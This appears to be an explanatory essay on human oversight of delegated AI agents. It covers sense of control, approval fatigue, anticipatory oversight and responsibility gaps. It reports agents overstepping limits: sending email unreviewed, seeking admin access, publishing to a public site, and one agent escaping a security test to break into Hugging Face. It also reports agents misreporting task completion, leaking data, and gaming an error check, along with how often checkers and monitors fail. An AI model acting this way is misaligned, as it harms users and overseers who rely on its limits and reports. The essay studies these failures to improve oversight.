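It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded its instructions. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted having told OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have paused for a review. A user in this position has authorised an action but wants another chance to think before it happens. That is reasonable, and shops offer the same chance when they ask customers to confirm an order. The documents and the email account belonged to the experiment, so we can't tell from the study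 whether students would be more cautious with their own.

### What people say they would hand over

A survey of 289 American adults, also reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, covered nine areas of life. Each respondent read one scenario from each area and rated how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average rating was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where 31.8 per cent of answers were "none".

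Respondents who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. An extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with a drop of 0.08 points in desired automation, whereas an extra point of trust went with a rise of 0.47. The survey can't establish that worry or trust causes the preference, since someone who already dislikes a tool may also find reasons to distrust it.

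Many respondents wrote that the AI could do much of a task while they kept the final say. For example, one wanted it to find an appointment but ask before confirming. The survey emphasises this "bounded autonomy", but only 8.8 per cent of the usable comments explicitly kept some power to review, approve or override. Perhaps other respondents took that power for granted. They were describing an imaginary agent, and it is easy to forget a confirmation step until the agent sends an email without one. In the communication scenarios, a quarter of the answers gave the AI the whole task, while the students who had just watched OpenClaw send a message wanted it to ask first. The groups and tasks differed, so the contrast proves little, but it is a reason not to base an agent's default settings on a questionnaire alone.

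The survey also mentions research on what users can lose even when a task goes well. People who publish text ghostwritten by an AI report feeling less ownership of it, and some young professionals say that ChatGPT takes away their sense of accomplishment when it removes the challenge. Ana may therefore feel less ownership or accomplishment even if every reply is better than the one she would have written. How much she loses depends on the message, and she probably loses little when it only confirms a dental appointment.

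### Feeling in control and being in control

This research on the sense of agency is about a feeling, which can be mistaken. Sally, the learner driver, turns right and feels that the direction of the car is up to her, although her instructor would have turned it right anyway. Ana could be in the same position if her provider added an "approve" button that only delayed each reply by ten seconds. She would press it, see the reply go out and feel that she had decided. She would find out that she hadn't if she pressed "reject", but she might not do that for months.

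People can also determine what happens and still feel less agency over it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to carry out an action than when they acted themselves. People who took orders felt less agency too, so an order can leave both parties feeling that the result wasn't quite their doing. The same review describes another experiment in which participants felt more agency when they had more options to choose from.

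Ana's position resembles that of the person giving orders. She may feel detached from a refusal that followed exactly from her instructions. That is a loss if she values feeling that the refusal was hers, but it doesn't mean she has lost control. The detachment could still lead her to lose control later. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that a weaker sense of agency is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. If that is right, someone who no longer feels that her agent's letters are hers may stop reading them and miss the one that needs correcting.

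Designers therefore can't rely on higher ratings alone. More options on the screen might make Ana feel more in control without changing what the agent does. A log she seldom opens might barely affect that feeling but make it much easier for her to correct a mistake. Anyone testing an agent should measure both how much control users feel and whether the agent changes course when they tell it to.

### Control of oneself and control of a person

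Nyholm thinks the value of control depends on who is controlling whom, or what, so having more of it may not always be a benefit. People admire self-control, and some philosophers treat it as good in itself, as part of virtue, dignity or personal autonomy. But most people condemn complete control over another adult, even if the person in charge uses it kindly.

He applies both ideas to machines. When someone uses an AI system to pursue her own goals, it may make sense to see the system as an extension of her agency, as some philosophers see a notebook as an extension of its owner's mind. Controlling the system would then be a kind of self-control. Losing control of it would be like getting drunk and losing control of one's car, which is embarrassing as well as dangerous. An organisation could likewise show a lack of self-control by failing to control its own systems.

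Robots that are humanlike in looks and behaviour are a different case. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks they can represent persons, as a statue can. Wanting complete control over a lifelike robot woman could then symbolise something ugly, even though the robot isn't wronged. He calls this a control dilemma, because it may be unsafe not to control such a robot and distasteful to control it. He advises against building humanoid robots without a strong reason, such as their use in therapy for autistic children, and recommends software and machines that don't look human instead.

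Ana's mail agent seems to be on the safe side of this line because it has no body and pursues her goals in her name. But if its maker gives it a first name, a warm voice and a habit of apologising, it may represent a person better than a clumsy metal robot does. The idea of extended agency, which was meant to be the reassuring part of Nyholm's view, also creates a problem. If the agent really is part of Ana's agency, a provider who can change its behaviour overnight has some control over Ana, which is the kind of control Nyholm finds troubling.

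One reply to Nyholm is that nobody sensible wants complete control of an AI system, since a machine whose every move someone had to determine would save no work. Even a jealous husband who dictates what his wife wears doesn't want to control everything she does. People want considerable control, and considerable control over other people is often proper. Teachers stop pupils from cheating, and the head of a research project makes sure that the team does the research. Their authority is limited to their role, so an employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with her religion. If controlling a real person can be acceptable, then merely representing such control can't be enough to make something wrong.

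The reply answers a general suspicion of control, but it leaves open whether the owner of a humanoid robot is more like a reasonable manager or a domineering husband. An employee usually agreed to take the job and can leave it, so a lifelike robot that can never refuse or leave doesn't represent an employee very well. Children and conscripts can't simply leave either, but their parents and officers answer to other people for how they treat them. Nyholm's worry is most convincing when the robot resembles an adult and its owner wants it to submit in everything.

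### Too much control

Control can also do harm when the thing being controlled is not a person or anything like one. Nyholm mentions "control freaks", whose mistake is to want too much of a good thing. Shneiderman's morphine pump, which limits how often patients can give themselves a dose, reflects a similar idea. Di Nucci develops this idea in *Too Much Control* (2022) and argues that writers on technology have overlooked it.

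Di Nucci argues that too much control in war can make a conflict harder to de-escalate. One possible reason is that neither side can pass off a stray missile as an accident if both know that each has precise command of its weapons. A government that might have accepted an apology then has to treat the strike as deliberate. This doesn't justify keeping weapons unreliable, because a country with poor command of its missiles will also fire more of them by mistake.

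He worries that control in health care can shift blame and guilt onto patients. A diabetic who receives a reading every few minutes can do more about her blood sugar than one who sees a doctor twice a year. But that control can also make her illness seem more like her fault. When the readings are bad, her family may ask why she didn't act, and she may ask herself the same question.

Something similar could happen to Ana if her agent let her approve every reply. She couldn't read all 200 messages a day with care, but her colleagues would know she had approved each one. When a clumsy refusal went out, they would assume she had meant it. She may be better off approving only the ten messages that matter and having the rest carry a plain notice that software wrote them.

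## How can a user control an agent that acts too fast to supervise?

Suppose Ana's agent answers each message in two seconds. It can answer all 200 in less than seven minutes, and if she skims each reply in 30 seconds, she will have read 13 by then. She could make it wait for her approval, but it would then work no faster than she reads. Requiring her approval only for the messages that matter would avoid most of that delay, provided that something can pick those messages out and she reads them carefully.

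### Why watching fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how computer control changed the work of industrial plant operators. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated as much as they could and left operators the rest, including watching for rare faults. But vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

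More happens in Ana's inbox than on a quiet control panel, so her attention may last longer. But if the agent makes two harmful mistakes in 200 replies, she still has to read 99 acceptable replies for every one she needs to stop.

A computer that follows fully specified rules can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following them. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls monitoring at a "meta-level". If the plant uses a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how he can judge that. Ana knows better than her agent whether she wants to speak at a school, so she is better placed than the operator to judge that decision. But when the agent has read a 40-page contract and she hasn't, she has the same problem he does.

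Automation can also hide failures. A controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings normal until it can't compensate any longer, and by then the problem may be too serious to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A mail agent that declines the wrong invitation in a courteous, well-written letter makes an error that is hard to notice.

An operator who notices a fault in time may still not be ready to deal with it. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time. If the agent has exchanged 11 emails with an angry publisher before Ana steps in, she has to read all 11 before she can write a sensible reply.

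### Approving without reading

Many AI agents ask their users for permission as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this wears users out. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. They are also trying to do their own work. To judge a single request properly, a user might have to know the agent's plan, its earlier steps, which tools it used and what information it gave them. The agent produces all this faster than the user can read it, and its account of its reasoning may not match what led to the action.

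Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

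An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six that the checker would have let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. But even if developers were three times as careful with their own code, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

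According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something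 went wrong.

An interruption doesn't always mean that someone was checking the agent's work. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in 32 per cent of the time to correct the agent or give it missing information, and 17 per cent of the time because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's wider platform, they had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex.

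The agent's questions may be more useful than the user's interruptions, because the user doesn't have to keep up with an agent that stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

All these figures describe one company's products, and the company's own AI did much of the classifying. They also come largely from programming, where people can undo most mistakes. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions on the wider platform appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example was sending an email to a customer. Ana's agent mostly sends email, so she can't supervise it as loosely as a programmer who can restore yesterday's files.

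### Five jobs for a supervisor

Watching is only one part of supervision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go back to Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which gives the supervisor five functions:

- *Plan*: Ana decides what the agent should do with invitations and which kinds matter to her.
- *Teach*: she turns that plan into settings and instructions.
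- *Monitor*: she follows what the agent is doing and looks for mistakes.
- *Intervene*: she stops it, corrects a reply or takes over the conversation.
- *Learn*: she works out what went wrong this week and changes her plan for the next.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) gives an earlier list with a sixth function, discovering when the computer has failed or finished. The list for AI agents should also include this as a separate function. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't. Ana's agent might similarly report that it has warned her editor about a late chapter when the message never arrived.

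Of these jobs, only monitoring and intervening have to keep pace with the agent. Ana can't correct a reply in time if she hasn't seen it, but she can plan and teach before the agent starts and learn after it has finished, taking as long as she likes. If she has half an hour a day for supervision and spends it all watching replies, she has no time left to improve the instructions that produced them. Baum and colleagues therefore want to move most of the work to before and after the agent acts.

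The user still has to do some monitoring, but not constantly. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Ana could read a report every evening, or the agent could alert her when a specified event occurs. They also borrow the term *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can handle, and ask how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. That number depends on the task, so Ana might manage three agents that sort newsletters but struggle with one that negotiates contracts.

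### Setting the rules beforehand

Baum and colleagues call their proposal *anticipatory oversight*. Before the agent starts, the user writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which covers four things. For Ana, it might include the following:

- *Purposes*: answer routine mail within a day, and put accuracy before speed if the two conflict.
- *Boundaries*: spend no more than 100 euros and never send out unpublished work.
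- *Considerations*: students' requests matter more than their short notice suggests.
- *Escalation triggers*: ask her when a message is of an unfamiliar kind, when the agent is unsure, or when a lot is at stake.

An agenda resembles a mandate, but it also gives the agent reasons it can use when no rule applies. In Baum and colleagues' terms, it lets the agent track the user's distal reasons, which are her broader plans and commitments.

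Ana doesn't have to think of everything at once. Much of the agenda follows from positions she already holds, since her university has a confidentiality policy and her job includes supervising students. Her positions can also conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to a funder, and she can settle some of these conflicts only when they come up. Most rules will also have exceptions. She may be happy for the agent to decline journalists she doesn't know, but not an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to express reasons that other reasons can outweigh, which a plain list of rules can't do.

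After the agent has worked for a while, the user inspects the results and revises the agenda. The main example is a research leader whose agent manages her correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full slot, but over a week most of the people it refuses are students, because they tend to ask late. Suppose the agent turns down 12 meetings for Ana, nine of them with students. She could have approved each refusal without noticing the pattern, as with the curt replies that offended her department. After reviewing the whole week, she can reserve two hours a week for students and tell the agent to alert her if more than a third of its refusals go to them. Before relying on the new rules, she could test them on copies of last month's mail.

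There is some evidence that people take a few large decisions more seriously than many small ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans as a matter of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they would catch. The agent also may not follow a good plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues consider it a risky shortcut to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, as experienced developers did in research they cite.

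### Which messages should reach the user?

The escalation triggers determine which messages Ana sees before the agent answers them. An invented example shows how much depends on choosing them well.

Suppose two of the agent's 200 replies each day would do harm. If Ana reads all 200 at 30 seconds each, she spends 100 minutes. Her attention is poor by the end, so assume she catches only 30 per cent of the harmful replies. On average, she misses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 of them a day.

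Now suppose the agent holds back only the 20 riskiest replies for her to review and sends the rest. These 20 include 80 per cent of the harmful replies, and because she has so few to read, she catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones among them. She misses 0.16 of the 1.6 harmful replies she reads, and another 0.4 are among the 180 sent without review. In total, 0.56 harmful replies go out, less than half as many as before, and her review takes ten minutes, a tenth of the time.

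If the ranking puts a share *s* of the harmful replies among the 20, she misses 2(1 − 0.9*s*) harmful replies. The table shows how many she misses as the ranking gets worse.

| What Ana reads | Share of harmful replies she sees | Minutes | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 100 | 1.40 |
| 20, ranked well | 80% | 10 | 0.56 |
| 20, ranked moderately well | 50% | 10 | 1.10 |
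| 20, ranked poorly | 33% | 10 | 1.40 |
| 20, picked at random | 10% | 10 | 1.82 |
| 20, all of them harmless | 0% | 10 | 2.00 |

Ana does as well as she would by reading everything only if the ranking puts at least a third of the harmful replies in the top 20. If the 20 were chosen at random, she would miss nearly all the harmful replies, and she might feel quite safe because the replies she read would usually be fine.

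A ranking can be worse than random if the agent produces it. An agent that mistakes an invitation from Ana's old school for a minor request will probably rate refusing it as low-risk because of that mistake. The triggers should therefore include some facts that a separate program could check without relying on the agent's opinion, such as whether the reply has an attachment, whether it refuses something, and whether Ana has written to this person before.

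The assumption that Ana catches 90 per cent is also generous. If she were no better than Anthropic's testers, she might catch 17 per cent of the harmful replies among the 20, the testers' rate early in a session. She would then stop 1.6 × 0.17, or about 0.27 harmful replies a day. If she read all 200 and caught 13.6 per cent, the testers' overall rate, she would stop 2 × 0.136, also about 0.27. Selective review would then save her an hour and a half but stop no more harmful replies.

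Ana would probably do better with the 20 letters if the agent showed her each incoming letter first, let her decide what to answer, and only then showed its draft. Mitchell and colleagues mention *anchoring bias*, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. Even at two minutes each, the 20 letters would take 40 minutes, well under half the time she would need to skim everything.

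Ana can also test the ranking by reading ten of the other 180 replies each day, picked at random. Over 30 days, she would find about 0.7 harmful replies if the ranking were good and about three if it were no better than chance. A month might not be enough to tell, but after several months she would have a fair idea of whether she could rely on the ranking.

### When the rules don't work

Baum and colleagues describe four ways anticipatory oversight can fail. In a *specification failure*, the user leaves something important out of the agenda, as Ana does if she never mentions her old school. In a *translation failure*, the user states it, but the system turns it into something cruder, for example by reducing "decline minor requests" to "decline unpaid talks". In a *compliance failure*, the system has the right rule, but the agent doesn't follow it. In an *inspection failure*, nobody compares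 what the agent did with the agenda, because the user skips the log or it is too long or obscure to read.

Any of the four failures could lead to the same refused invitation, but they need different remedies. Ana can fix a specification failure by rewriting her instructions, and she can start reading a log she has neglected. Rewriting the instructions won't help with a compliance failure like the one Summer Yue described with OpenClaw, which the provider has to fix.

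It is hard to say how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic checker, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. ("Seriously harmful" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a business is using.) The rates for all sessions are presumably much lower, since the flagged ones had already looked suspicious. The checker may not account for the whole difference, because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm. Still, the figures show that agents sometimes do serious damage without an explicit request, even when a person approves their actions.

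In some of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude went beyond what its task allowed while trying to finish it. Someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The checker stopped both actions. In tests cited by Baum and colleagues, Shapira and others also found agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information.

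A capable agent may therefore not keep to a stated limit, so an agenda needs something to enforce it. Baum and colleagues list three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the agent respond to the agenda, restrictions built into its decision process, and barriers outside it. Ana's mail server could refuse to send any file from the folder that holds her unpublished work. This barrier would work at the agent's speed and wouldn't depend on its judgement. But it couldn't stop the agent from describing her findings in its own words, and no mail server can enforce an instruction to be considerate to students. For that, Ana has to rely on the agent's training and her own inspections.

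External checks can fail too. Bainbridge thought only automatic alarms could monitor for rare faults, but she asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. Anthropic's checker let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, but that doesn't help when the checker fails to block a dangerous command. Ana can test her barriers by trying to send herself a harmless file from the protected folder.

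### Does it give only an illusion of control?

Ana could have an agenda, a log and a record of revisions, and so appear to control the agent, without actually controlling it. Similarly, a company might hold an inspection every month because a regulator expects one, file the minutes and change nothing. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They accept that their proposal can't rule it out, but say that it makes the illusion easier to detect, because a real agenda includes reasons and a real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. They also hold that the user is accountable for the results whether or not she completed the formalities, which gives her a reason to do more than complete them.

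This reply helps only if somebody looks closely enough to tell a real inspection from a staged one. A more direct test is to change the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Ana could tell the agent to refer every invitation from a school to her, then ask a friend who teaches to send one. If the agent declines the invitation without asking her, her agenda isn't controlling that part of its work. If it refers the invitation to her, she has some evidence that she controls how it handles school invitations, but not everything else.

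Such a test also depends on how quickly changes take effect. If Ana revises a rule on Monday and the agent follows the old one until Friday, she can't use Wednesday's log to check whether the new rule works. Baum and colleagues therefore require that revisions reach the agent reliably and in time for the next inspection. They also require that the user be able to read the record, so a million separate justifications would fail even if they were all correct.

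A stronger objection is that inspection has the same problem as watching, since reading logs is tedious, mistakes in them are rare, and Ana may skim them as carelessly as she used to skim permission requests. Baum and colleagues admit that their method is demanding and will fail in practice if the user has no support. Inspection still has some advantages over watching, because she can stop when she is tired, and software can gather a week's refusals onto one page, where a pattern is easier to see. But if the agent has sent her manuscript to a rival, she will find out too late, so she still needs barriers or prior approval for irreversible actions.

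Baum and colleagues argue that if effective oversight requires all this and present systems can't provide it, people should postpone high-risk uses instead of lowering the standard. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that present systems fall short. Bainbridge similarly argued that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A mail agent seldom poses such serious risks, and Ana can decide about one task at a time. She could let it confirm dental appointments unsupervised and keep answering invitations herself.

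## Who is morally answerable when a delegated system does harm?

Suppose Ana also has her agent answer colleagues' questions about her research. Her doctoral student Lena has found something surprising, and the two of them plan to publish it in the autumn. In May, a researcher at another university asks how the project is going, and the agent replies with a friendly summary that includes Lena's result. By August the researcher's group has confirmed and published the result, and Lena has lost the main finding of her thesis.

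Lena has good reason to be upset, but it isn't obvious who she should be upset with. Ana didn't write the message and never saw it. The engineers who built the agent have never heard of Lena. Courts have their own ways of deciding who must pay, but Lena may also want to know whether she can fairly blame anyone and whether anyone owes her an explanation. Someone may owe her an explanation even if nobody is to blame.

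### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly put two conditions on blame. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and she must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing and what it might lead to. A driver whose brakes fail the day after an inspection doesn't meet the control condition. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle controls her hands but doesn't know what is in the bottle.

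With most machines, somebody meets both conditions. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. If a man burns down his house with one, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. For less familiar devices, the manufacturer provides a manual that describes what the machine will do, and this transfers control to the operator.

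In 2004, Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so its maker can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
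3. Its operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
4. It will therefore do some harm for which it isn't fair to hold anyone responsible.
5. Society won't give up such machines, so there will be more and more harm of this kind.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias doesn't regard such errors as defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

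The second step is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer that can't predict a particular mistake may still know how often mistakes happen. Suppose agents like Ana's reveal something confidential once in every 100,000 messages. At 200 messages a day, she can expect 0.73 leaks a year, and a provider with 10,000 such customers can expect 7,300. The provider doesn't know that Lena will be among the victims, but it can hardly claim that the leaks were a surprise. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they guarantee nothing about the individual case. But blame doesn't require that much knowledge. A man who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is to blame for the injuries even if he couldn't have said whom he would hit.

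Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost and blames no one. So a harm without a culprit is a responsibility gap only if there is some reason to think that somebody *should* be responsible for it.

### A bombing that nobody ordered

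War may provide such a reason. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft acts on its own calculation, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction or misunderstood orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

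Sparrow's first premise is that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least an army owes its enemies, whose families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He argues that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed in the wrong place, but not for the choices of a weapon that really selects its own targets, because the officer's orders influence those choices without determining them.

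The last candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. Since none of the candidates is responsible, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

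Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commander doesn't control each killing but too immature to be responsible themselves. The comparison also suggests a reply to his argument. Most people would blame an officer who gave rifles to ten-year-olds, and would blame him more because he couldn't control them. Sparrow worries that holding an officer *entirely* responsible for a machine's actions would be unfair. But we can blame the officer for sending an uncontrollable weapon into battle without treating him as if he had ordered what it did.

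The first premise is also specific to killing. Nobody thinks it is wrong to use email unless someone can be blamed for every possible leak. Still, Lena, like the relatives of the dead soldiers, wants to know what happened and why.

Sparrow's doubts about punishing machines also apply to office software. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an agent that has to fix a failing physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening an error check, which would hide a real problem. A scientist who did that would know she was risking her career. The agent has no career to risk, and although engineers can retrain it or shut it down, doing so is repair rather than punishment. Giving it a strong interest in its own survival might only teach it to hide its mistakes.

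DeBardeleben also discusses a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and no human directed each step. DeBardeleben nevertheless objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because people at OpenAI had decided to tell it to pursue advanced attacks, make it less likely to refuse, and rely on a barrier that failed. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly blames the displacement of human responsibility rather than the autonomy of machines.

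### Four gaps, or a gap in control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has run several problems together. They use "accountability" only for the duty to explain oneself, and distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* arises when nobody is blameworthy for a wrong, because AI has made it harder to predict and prevent.
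- A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can't explain their actions to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, and Ana may be unable to tell Lena why the agent mentioned the result.
- A *public accountability gap* arises when public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens, for example because a private contractor's system shaped them.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who design or use AI aren't aware of their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it.

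Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability. In Lena's case, a good log could close the second gap and leave the first open, since Ana might be able to explain exactly how the leak happened and still not be to blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that learning machines didn't create culpability gaps. Large bureaucracies already caused harms that many people contributed to but no single person was to blame for. They argue that these gaps matter because people who can expect to avoid blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and people may turn their anger on a scapegoat when it has no proper target.

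Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. On their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm, so no responsible person is missing, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. If a simple filter would cut leaks from one in 100,000 messages to one in ten million, an agent without it may well have a control gap, even in a year when it leaks nothing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare two things: how much an agent causally controls, and how much moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. The gap is the mismatch between them.

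This approach lets engineers look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But it does little to help Lena afterwards. If the risk was acceptable and she was unlucky, nobody is to blame, and the theory doesn't settle what anyone owes her.

The philosopher Peter Königs is sceptical for other reasons. In his 2022 article *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, he asks those who believe in the gaps to say more clearly when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. He answers the worry about bad consequences and Sparrow's worry about just war. Why anyone should worry is a fair question in Lena's case. Even if nobody deserved blame, fines could give the provider a reason to be careful, and insurance could pay for an extra year of her doctorate. But neither would give her an explanation of why her supervisor's software gave away her result.

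### The decision to delegate

Ana chose to let the agent answer questions about research, though she didn't choose the message. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, builds a theory on choices of this kind. One of her examples is a robot that helps care-home residents stand up and adapts to their preferences. A resident named Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, a combination nobody could have foreseen. The robot pulls too hard and injures his shoulders and wrists.

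Porter argues that such a harm is *attributable* to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, meaning that it can count in a moral assessment of them. This applies both to the people who put the robot to work and to those who designed, constrained and approved it, even if they had no control or knowledge at the moment of the injury. Porter separately asks whether they are *blameworthy*. They are if they were negligent, but also if they ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or if the delegation served no purpose that could justify it.

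This is like tracing a crash to a drunk driver's decision to drink, except that the decision to delegate may have been sensible. Ana had a good reason to hand over most of her 200 daily messages. Handing over questions about unpublished research is harder to defend if it saved her five minutes a week. The risk also fell largely on Lena, who hadn't agreed to it.

Sharing responsibility with the developer creates a further puzzle, because each party may be able to say truthfully that fixing its own part would have made no difference. Suppose Ana's instructions, the provider's filter and the university's mail server all failed, and that stopping the leak required at least two of them to work. If only one party had fixed its part, the leak would still have happened.

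van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a similar case, in which three people independently pour a substance into a lake and two portions are enough to poison it. Fischer and Ravizza's test for control over consequences seems to let all three off, since the lake would have been poisonous whatever any one of them did. Van de Poel and Sand think this is wrong and suggest a weaker test: there must be at least one possible situation in which the person's action would have made a difference. Ana, the provider and the university all pass it. If the provider's filter had worked, for example, better instructions from Ana would have prevented the leak. Van de Poel and Sand admit that their test may be too weak, because almost anyone might make a difference in some situation.

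### An answer without fault

Baum and colleagues discuss a case much like Lena's, in which an agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They argue that the agent's user owes an answer even if she did nothing wrong. They call this *strict moral answerability*, an idea from earlier work by one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. Being answerable means being open to a demand for reasons. This answerability is strict because it doesn't depend on fault, much as some legal offences don't require intention or negligence.

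The argument starts from Ana's role as Lena's supervisor, which gives her a duty to guard Lena's confidential work. Once she delegates, she fulfils that duty by overseeing the agent properly, or by not using it where she can't oversee it properly. If the kind of harm she had to guard against then occurs, she must be ready to explain what she did to prevent it.

David Shoemaker, another philosopher, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If Ana couldn't have foreseen the message, she seems to have had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. Ana couldn't have stopped this particular message in May, but in January she could have taken precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak, so she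 had an opportunity even if she couldn't have foreseen the leak.

Ana can answer Lena by justifying what she did, showing that her instructions were adequate. She can offer an excuse, admitting that they were inadequate but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. She might also show that the leak came from somewhere else, or that guarding against it was never part of her role. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

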